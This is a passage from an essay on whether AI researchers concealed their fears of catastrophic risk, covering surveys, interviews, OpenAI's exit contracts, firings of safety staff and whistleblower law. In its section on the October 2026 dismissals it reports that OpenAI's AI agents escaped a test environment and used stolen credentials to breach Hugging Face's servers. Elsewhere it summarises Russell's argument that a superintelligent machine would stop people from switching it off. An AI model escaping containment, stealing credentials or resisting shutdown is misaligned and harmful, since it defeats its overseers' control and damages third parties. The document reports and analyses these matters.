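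Krueger now campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a reason to remember his early isolation vividly. But he also reproduces an email he sent to the group when Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was in the news. He told his colleagues that he agreed more with the "alarmists" than with the critics, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his. The exchange confirms that he held an unpopular view and defended it. It also shows that a student could argue at length with his supervisor about the subject, which suggests it was not completely taboo.

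In testimony to Canada's Parliament, Krueger said that extinction risk was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it. He also said that when he arrived, nobody was really thinking about it. If so, most of his colleagues had no worry to hide, though a taboo might help explain why they had never considered the question. He named no one who had lost a post or a grant. His own career prospered, but people who gave up on research because of the taboo would be much harder to find.

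Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Axios in *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) that his professors had been sceptical of his passion for AI, especially his plan to pursue it in a company. "I never cared about that," he said. The professors doubted his ambitions, and he does not describe hiding any fear from them. His co-founder Shane Legg was open about both the ambition and the danger. Legg's doctoral thesis warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and called for preparation. According to TIME, he later raised the likely timing and risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. Because he was the one hiring, he could do this more safely than a junior academic could.

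### What researchers said in 2015

Khatchadourian's article describes a conversation at a Royal Society conference in London between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

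These remarks show that Hinton already doubted whether people could control a superior machine, eight years before he left Google and spoke about the danger. But he also thought such a machine was at least 55 years away, which gave him little reason to campaign. The remarks do not show that he was hiding his concern, since he made them in a crowd of researchers and to a reporter. In the second part of his *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger remembers Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio all playing down the risk in the media during this period. If Hinton was calmer in those interviews than he was with Bostrom, he may have softened his view for the public, but Krueger quotes nothing that would allow the comparison.

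Alexander published his list in May 2015 to answer articles claiming that real AI researchers were not worried. He included only prestigious academics and industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a singularity, when machines begin to improve themselves rapidly. He found ten living researchers and added two who had died, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Every entry relies on public statements, so the list is evidence that senior researchers could speak openly, but it doesn't show what a doctoral student could safely say. Not everyone on the list was alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's heirs.

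One entry, by Stuart Russell, does report hidden concern. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, had tried to interest other academics in the problem. He wrote that senior people who had never shown any public concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". One would expect to hear this under pluralistic ignorance, and Russell was well placed to hear it. But he gave no names or numbers, and colleagues who shared his worry were more likely to confide in him. People can also take an issue seriously without expecting a catastrophe. In 2026 Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that heads of AI companies say in private that they wish they could stop, though he said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said so publicly.

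Alexander thought that sceptics and believers largely agreed. Both expected human-level AI to be some way off, opposed bans on research and accepted that a few people should start work on the problem. Even LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, said that people should think about the danger and develop guidelines, though he considered it very unlikely and distant. Alexander thought journalists had created a false impression by quoting the same few sceptics and leaving out other opinions. Such coverage alone could have led researchers to underestimate each other's concern.

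### Russell on denial

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell complained that instead of thinking hard about the risks, people had put great effort into "various forms of denial". Some researchers argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Many said that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Russell replied that a superintelligent machine would anticipate this and prevent it, whatever its objective, because it could not achieve that objective once switched off.

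Russell's most striking example was a report in which AI100, a group that studies the future of AI, judged superhuman robots "probably" not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. If the report's writers privately believed superhuman AI was possible, they were falsifying their views. But Russell offered no private statement from any of them, and people who feel under attack can sincerely adopt bad arguments. His article is therefore better evidence of motivated reasoning than of hidden concern.

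### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. All but five were selected from people who had written 2021 papers for NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), the first eleven published interviews were video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid these participants and promised to share only anonymised transcripts. Gates gave them reasons to worry about advanced AI and asked what they thought.

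Gates was about as safe a listener as a researcher hiding a fear of ridicule could have hoped for. Yet Gates found that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead and had not heard of AI alignment. Across the 97 interviews, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of alignment. Five people whom Gates had chosen individually, because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful, were exceptions who had thought unusually hard about it.

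Gates also presented participants with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five called it valid at some point in the conversation, while 40 gave only other responses. Thirty of those 55 had not heard of alignment before. Some may have had the same worry under another name, but many were probably hearing the argument for the first time. Those who rejected it argued, for example, that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them.

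About five or six months later, 51 per cent of the participants Gates followed up with said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A single conversation is more likely to have that effect on people with unsettled opinions than on people who have been concealing firm ones. The numbers are rough, because Gates skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested, and one helper coded most of the answers. Still, the interviews suggest that more researchers kept quiet from inattention than from fear.

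### Bengio and the avoided thought

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and Krueger's former supervisor, explains his own earlier silence. He says he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book and understood its argument intellectually, but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. His explanation fits neither fear of colleagues nor simple inattention.

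Bengio describes the reason as emotional. A scientist who accepts the danger must ask whether their life's work has done harm, and people who want to think well of themselves look for reassuring arguments instead. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he compares the experience to believing you have acted well your whole life, then learning you have been building a bomb. In Katz and Allport's terms, Bengio had lacked insight rather than candour, since he was not withholding a settled belief.

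He also had technical reasons for doubt. He thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that the systems in his laboratory were not capable enough to pose a threat, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. ChatGPT's performance changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2023. By then he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years.

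Krueger's diary supports this account. Around the time of Bostrom's book, Bengio played down the danger on Radio-Canada, then sent the broadcast to his research group with an article criticising an open letter on AI risk, so he was telling his students the same thing as the public. Krueger recalls that by about 2016 Bengio had come to see the concern as valid but not urgent, which matches Bengio's own description of his views in 2019. Neither man's account can show how far Bengio was persuaded by his technical reasons and how far he welcomed them because they spared him a painful thought.

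### Softening by people who were already worried

Some people who had openly studied catastrophic risk also toned down their message. Khatchadourian watched Bostrom do so at the Royal Society. Bostrom told the audience that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full potential. He urged them to consider the dangers of careless design but avoided talk of existential risk. A scientist who knew only the speech would have underestimated his concern, although his darker views were available in his book.

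Krueger suspected something similar in the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, which called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". He told his research group in the email that the agenda lacked urgency and that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He was guessing at the motive, but his email shows that the complaint is at least a decade old.

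In their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused people in AI safety of privately wanting to stop the race towards human-level AI while publicly backing milder measures to preserve their credibility. They considered this dishonest and self-defeating, because people cannot coordinate around a belief that each of them hides.

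In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker. In his view, speakers who mention extinction with embarrassment invite others to find the idea embarrassing, and they are more likely to get a serious hearing if they treat it as a plain and serious problem.

Defenders of measured language reply that officials and scientists stop listening to people who sound extreme, and that a modest proposal can open the way to a larger one. The 2015 letter gives them some support. Several years earlier, a panel of AI researchers at Asilomar in California had ended in scepticism about the whole subject, but many prominent researchers signed the letter's cautious appeal. However, deep learning had also produced a run of unexpected successes in the meantime, and leading researchers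 also signed the much blunter 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Krueger initiated.

Even as the topic became more respectable, researchers did not always engage with it. Krueger found that by about 2016 they no longer tended to mock him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs it would be impolite to discuss.

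Restrained language can be candid, as when someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent calls it a serious possibility. Bengio warns against expressing certainty of doom, since nobody has grounds for it. He also recalls that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 over a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi thought about 10 per cent likely. Fermi believed the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard believed it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who shares Fermi's idea of caution might understate a danger out of scientific habit, without considering what colleagues would say about her.

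Leahy, Alfour and Soares have a stronger case when the speaker's private view is much darker than her public one. Her listeners cannot tell whether her moderation is tactical or sincere, so they misjudge what experts believe. On the separate question of whether bluntness would persuade more officials, both sides rely mostly on their own experience of such conversations, but officials who respond warmly in a meeting may still do nothing afterwards.

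### Doubts that researchers probably meant

Fear of ridicule cannot explain why some researchers argued publicly that the danger was small, since they could have said nothing. Many gave technical reasons. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. LeCun argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell rejects all these arguments, but their weaknesses are not evidence that the researchers secretly disbelieved them.

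Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, had explored the philosophical questions decades earlier and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. He conceded to Khatchadourian that he might be wrong and asked for evidence. The dispute over evidence took place openly in print. Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and reported that they did not see superintelligence as a threat, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its arguments, not to surveys.

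The scepticism of the Asilomar panel is harder to explain by stigma. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional association, had convened the panel to discuss long-term dangers and wanted participants to consider even scenarios they thought crazy, so raising the subject there can hardly have been shameful. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, said it would be hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty of safety for fifty years. Even so, Bart Selman, a co-organiser, summed up the mood as "it's not going to happen". Some panellists worried about raising unfounded alarm, however, so concern for the field's reputation may still have affected what they wrote.

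Researchers also underestimated progress when the question had nothing to do with risk. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to be able to describe the content of images. A month later, Google announced a system that could caption images. Researchers who expected such slow progress had no fear of the technology to hide.

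In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, gives a first-hand example of plainly sincere doubt. In 2019 he went to a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the implications of its language model GPT-2, because he believed the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable.

Private answers from the period suggest a mixture of views. In a survey summarised by the World Economic Forum in 2014, AI scientists gave an average probability of 8 per cent to "existential catastrophe" from human-level AI, and 40 per cent to an outcome that was "on balance good". The 8 per cent average is far from the confident dismissal that Alexander found in the press, though a few very worried respondents may have raised it, as they did in the AI Impacts survey.

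### Whether concern still costs status in universities

The stigma has weakened. In *Facing AI extinction* (April 2023), Krueger asked why more experts did not weigh in, shortly after the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about AI killing everyone. Three years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust, and wrote that most people could then die.

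Evidence about universities is thinner and mostly anecdotal. Krueger, a professor who speaks about extinction at every opportunity, says that some open hostility remains. He says the usual objection used to be that human-level AI was too far off to matter, but now it is that the whole subject is hype or a corporate scam. The new objection may deter young academics as much as the old one did, since it casts doubt on their independence rather than their judgment.

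Others object that catastrophic risk draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a journalist's complaint that Bengio had talked about AI deceiving its creators while neglecting fake videos and chatbots' effects on mental health. It also describes a keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that AI researchers were having the wrong nightmares. Both criticisms assume that researchers, at least those as eminent as Bengio, now discuss catastrophe freely. Doctoral students and untenured staff have more to lose, and anecdotes about famous professors reveal little about them. A better test would compare hiring committees' ratings of otherwise identical candidates who do and do not mention extinction risk in their research statements.

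## Contracts, publication review and dismissal

Researchers at frontier AI companies who speak out can lose their colleagues' respect, and their employer can also enforce a contract that forbids criticism, block or change their papers, or fire them. OpenAI's own documents prove that it used such contracts. It is much harder to show how much concern about catastrophic risk employers have kept from the public, because most of the known disputes over papers were about other subjects, and OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired in 2026 disagree about why they were fired.

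### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement covers a company's secrets, but someone who has signed one may still call the company reckless as long as she reveals nothing confidential. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to make both promises. The ban on criticism was for life, and people who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, put nearly $2 million at risk.

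Many companies pay departing staff extra for a promise not to criticise them, and those who refuse lose only the extra money. But OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. Documents that Vox published on 22 May gave departing staff as little as a week to decide. They also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which they could turn their equity into cash, which mattered because the company had no publicly traded shares.

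OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and found it embarrassing. Vox then reported that his signature was on the incorporation papers that gave the company the power to take back equity, though that does not prove he read them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

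Altman's assurance that OpenAI never carried out the threat tells us little about its effect, because a threat can work without being carried out. But the agreements covered every kind of criticism. Some people who signed may have had nothing to say about catastrophic risk, and others may have wanted to complain about their managers.

Miller and McFarland found that silence misleads people more when speaking up seems possible, so the secrecy of the agreements probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. Before May 2024, a scientist who noticed that people left OpenAI without complaint had no reason to suspect a contract and could reasonably assume they were satisfied. Staff could still talk to each other, so the agreements could hide concern from the public without causing any pluralistic ignorance within OpenAI. Now that the agreements are public, people may make the opposite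 mistake and treat every "no comment" from a former employee as hidden alarm.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to ask the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays to informants. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations, so such terms could be illegal even if OpenAI never enforced them. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

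Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, on milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it had begun removing them in June, and that the practice conflicted with the company's mission. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. A cautious former employee might have preferred a signed release to a promise on a forum. The statement shows that non-disparagement terms were used outside OpenAI, even at a company whose founders spoke openly about catastrophic risk.

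### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories listed several dangers, including the loss of control of AI systems, which they thought could lead to human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

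Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. The other two had left the company, but most of the former employees who signed gave their names. This is what one would expect if people feared their employer, although some may just have wanted to avoid publicity, and 13 people are too few to measure how common the fear was.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss their concerns in public, as long as staff did not reveal trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after other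 channels had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and an employee who judged wrongly could not take back what she had published. The other three would do an employer little harm beyond embarrassment.

Platformer pointed out that the signatories offered few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their confidentiality agreements may explain this, but readers could not tell whether a given signatory was holding back alarming facts or had none to report. Even when an insider is free to say that she is worried, confidentiality can keep her from sharing the evidence that might persuade other scientists.

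Seven former OpenAI employees signed the letter after the company let former staff speak. One might have expected more to speak out if OpenAI's agreements had been holding back many worried people. But the small number is weak evidence that few others were worried, because former staff still had to keep the company's secrets, many still held equity in it, and some had friends there.

### Review of papers before publication

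Companies usually review their scientists' papers before allowing them to be submitted. A reviewer can ask for changes, delay a paper or stop it. If a reviewer cuts a warning from a paper, the employer has censored it. Researchers censor themselves when they learn what reviewers dislike and leave it out of the draft. Self-censorship may well be the larger effect, and it is much harder to detect because there is no record of a deleted sentence.

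The clearest evidence that a leading AI company has reviewed papers for tone comes from Google. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had told researchers, in internal documents, to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before working on certain "sensitive topics", including the analysis of faces, the sorting of people by race or gender, the oil industry and China. In at least three cases Google asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems. Margaret Mitchell, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, warned that such interference would amount to censorship.

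None of these papers was about catastrophic risk, but the affair shows that a large AI company could soften its scientists' published conclusions. Outsiders learned of this only because somebody leaked the documents.

Google DeepMind's publication rules later became stricter, mainly for commercial reasons. Current and former staff told the Financial Times in April 2025 that strategically valuable papers on generative AI now faced a six-month delay, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. They said the company was reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than rival models, including on safety. Google DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

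A paper showing that one chatbot is less safe than another may matter to users but have no bearing on extinction. Google DeepMind published a long paper on preventing severe harm from AGI in the same week as the Financial Times report, so the stricter rules evidently did not ban the subject. They may still have blocked particular results that would have made the danger look more pressing.

The dispute at OpenAI in late 2025 was over research on AI's effect on jobs and the economy, so it has no direct bearing on whether researchers hide fears of catastrophe. Windows Central, citing WIRED, reported that at least two researchers had left because they thought the company was too guarded about what it published. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that his team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer,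 Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer of AI it also had to build solutions to the problems it studied.

The only claim about publication that concerns catastrophic risk comes from Kokotajlo. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff felt a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo had worked there and was describing his own field, so his account deserves some weight. But he had left in protest, and he gave no example of a paper the company stopped or a sentence it removed. A dated draft with a reviewer's comments would be far better evidence.

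### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The firings followed a security breach in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

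OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found that they violated clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It published no details and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

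The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They warned that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that staff had become "afraid to speak". They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

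Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation but never in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act when she asked them to remove the access. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

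More details emerged later that month. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

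The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive, while OpenAI's rules may have required him to let somebody else decide what was sensitive. People who care about privacy commonly use disappearing messages, but these also prevent an employer from checking what an employee has shared. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have been willing to overlook the same breach by staff who caused it less trouble. Testing this would require information on how the company treated similar breaches by employees who were not involved in safety, which OpenAI has not published.

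In a letter on 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

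OpenAI had dismissed people in disputed circumstances before. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his firing in 2024, when he was a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shown to three outside researchers after checking it for secrets. He thought the real cause was a memo he had written warning the board about poor security, but OpenAI denied this. In January 2026, Sayidali and colleagues report, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her objections had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the case shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish why a company fired someone.

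Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety, so they were not hiding their concern. Their dismissal matters here because of what their colleagues may have learned from it. Wang thought the message was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Employees who believe OpenAI's account should conclude only that they must follow the rules on information. But the company did not explain which actions broke those rules, so cautious employees may also avoid harmless conversations.

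It is uncertain whether staff became more afraid. The three researchers said that colleagues were afraid to speak, but this is a second-order belief and may be wrong, though they had presumably talked to some of those colleagues. The anonymous surveys of AI researchers did not ask whether respondents felt free to speak. A company could ask its staff this every year and publish the answers, but employees might not trust a survey run by the employer they were afraid of.

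Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin cites the House members' letter for this account, and the letter cites The New York Times. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the newspaper's story to 29 September. Managers therefore knew about the concern for months while scientists elsewhere could not take it into account.

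### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to control what their employees disclose. Rivals and foreign governments want the designs of leading models, and an employee cannot always tell which details would help them. Free Press Journal reported that, shortly before OpenAI fired the three researchers, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. The allegation has no stated connection with the three, but it helps explain why the company was worried about leaks.

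Revealing some secrets can also be dangerous. A full account of how an AI agent broke out of a test could help criminals copy the method. Leaked designs could let competitors catch up sooner, which might speed up the race that many safety researchers want to slow. A company may also show outside evaluators more of its systems if it can trust everyone involved to share information only through agreed channels. The Right to Warn signatories accepted part of this case, since their demand for open criticism made an exception for trade secrets.

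These arguments justify protecting information, but not a lifelong ban on criticism, still less a ban on mentioning the ban, because a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work. Defending a non-disparagement agreement as a way to end a dispute for good makes most sense when both parties give something up. That defence is weak when a researcher resigns on good terms and then learns that her earnings depend on signing.

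One weakness of confidentiality rules is that the company usually decides what counts as confidential. It can call a test result sensitive because attackers might exploit it or because the public would find it alarming, and often both are true. An independent reviewer with access to the material could distinguish the two reasons. Without one, outsiders must take the word of either the employer or the employee, and neither is free to prove their claim in public.

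### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety only if they work for the government. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, protections for employees of private companies generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts. An AI researcher who believes that her company is doing something dangerous but legal may therefore have no protection.

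California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier AI companies from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

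The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger is not protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments and notes that they also weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Sayidali and colleagues object to the high threshold of harm. A fear of human extinction would meet that threshold, but an employee who has it may still struggle to show that the danger is specific, and the law does not protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

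A 2019 European Union directive protects workers, contractors and others who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the AI Act. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, and it protects people who go public if official channels have failed or if the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. An employee could therefore report her company for skipping this assessment, but she would have no breach to report if she thought the company had done everything the Act requires and the model was still too dangerous.

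The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two organisations later wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. More than a year after its introduction, the bill was still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. If Congress adopts neither version before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

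In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared the bill with good practice elsewhere. They support the bill and want to strengthen it. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that AI poses a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. These workers could report to a manager with authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. To win a retaliation case, an employee would need to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, and she could get her job back with double the lost pay. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement against a protected report.

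Gitau and colleagues also found several gaps in the bill. It does not protect people who go public, even when every other channel has failed. It refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. It leaves foreign staff exposed if their visas depend on their jobs. It also does not mention equity, and the law on unvested equity, which employees have not yet earned in full, is unsettled. Jacob Coxon, for example, had unvested equity at stake when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

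The bill would also not cover the staff of private, independent evaluators such as METR, and it does not include these evaluators among the people to whom an AI company's employee could safely report. So even if the bill had been law in October 2026, it might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR unless he had also raised the same concerns with a manager or a regulator.

### Why opinions about future risk are hard to protect

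Whistleblower laws mostly deal with facts about particular events. If someone reports that a company hid a test result or ignored a safety rule, an investigator can look for documents that show it. A researcher who says there is a 10 per cent chance that the systems her industry builds five years from now will escape human control is making a forecast. Her company may have broken no rule, its competitors are doing the same work, and an investigator could not confirm or refute her number.

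A law that protects employees who report dangers as well as crimes only partly helps one who warns of human extinction. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which involved a government employee, a federal appeals court held that whether a danger is "substantial and specific" depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. Harm that could arise only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. Extinction is as serious as harm can be, but a company's lawyers would argue that it is improbable, distant and speculative. The employee would then have to persuade a judge that her belief in the danger was reasonable even though many of her colleagues rejected it.

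British law, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, raises a similar difficulty. It protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same law to mean more probable than not, although that case concerned a breach of a legal duty rather than a danger to safety. On that reading, a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, would not qualify for protection on that estimate alone. She might do better to argue that a 5 per cent chance of disaster already endangers people, as a car with unreliable brakes does.

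An employee has a stronger claim to legal protection when she can connect her fear to a particular system. Sayidali and colleagues imagine someone at OpenAI who had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's servers. She could have named the model, the test and the missing safeguard. Current law might not protect her, but the proposed Act probably would if she told a regulator. Such protection favours people who work on testing and security. A researcher whose worry rests on a general argument about machines more intelligent than people has much less to report.

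Limits on contracts would help a former employee who is worried about risk more than a right to report wrongdoing would. The first demand in the Right to Warn letter is that companies end agreements that forbid criticism over risk. This would let her state her opinion without proving that the danger was specific, likely or near. Gitau and colleagues propose a narrower rule, modelled on the SEC's, that would stop companies from using such agreements to discourage protected reports. That rule would help someone who wants to contact a regulator, but not someone who wants to tell an interviewer, or a panel writing a scientific assessment, that she thinks her former employer's plans are too dangerous.

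## Researchers who left companies and then spoke

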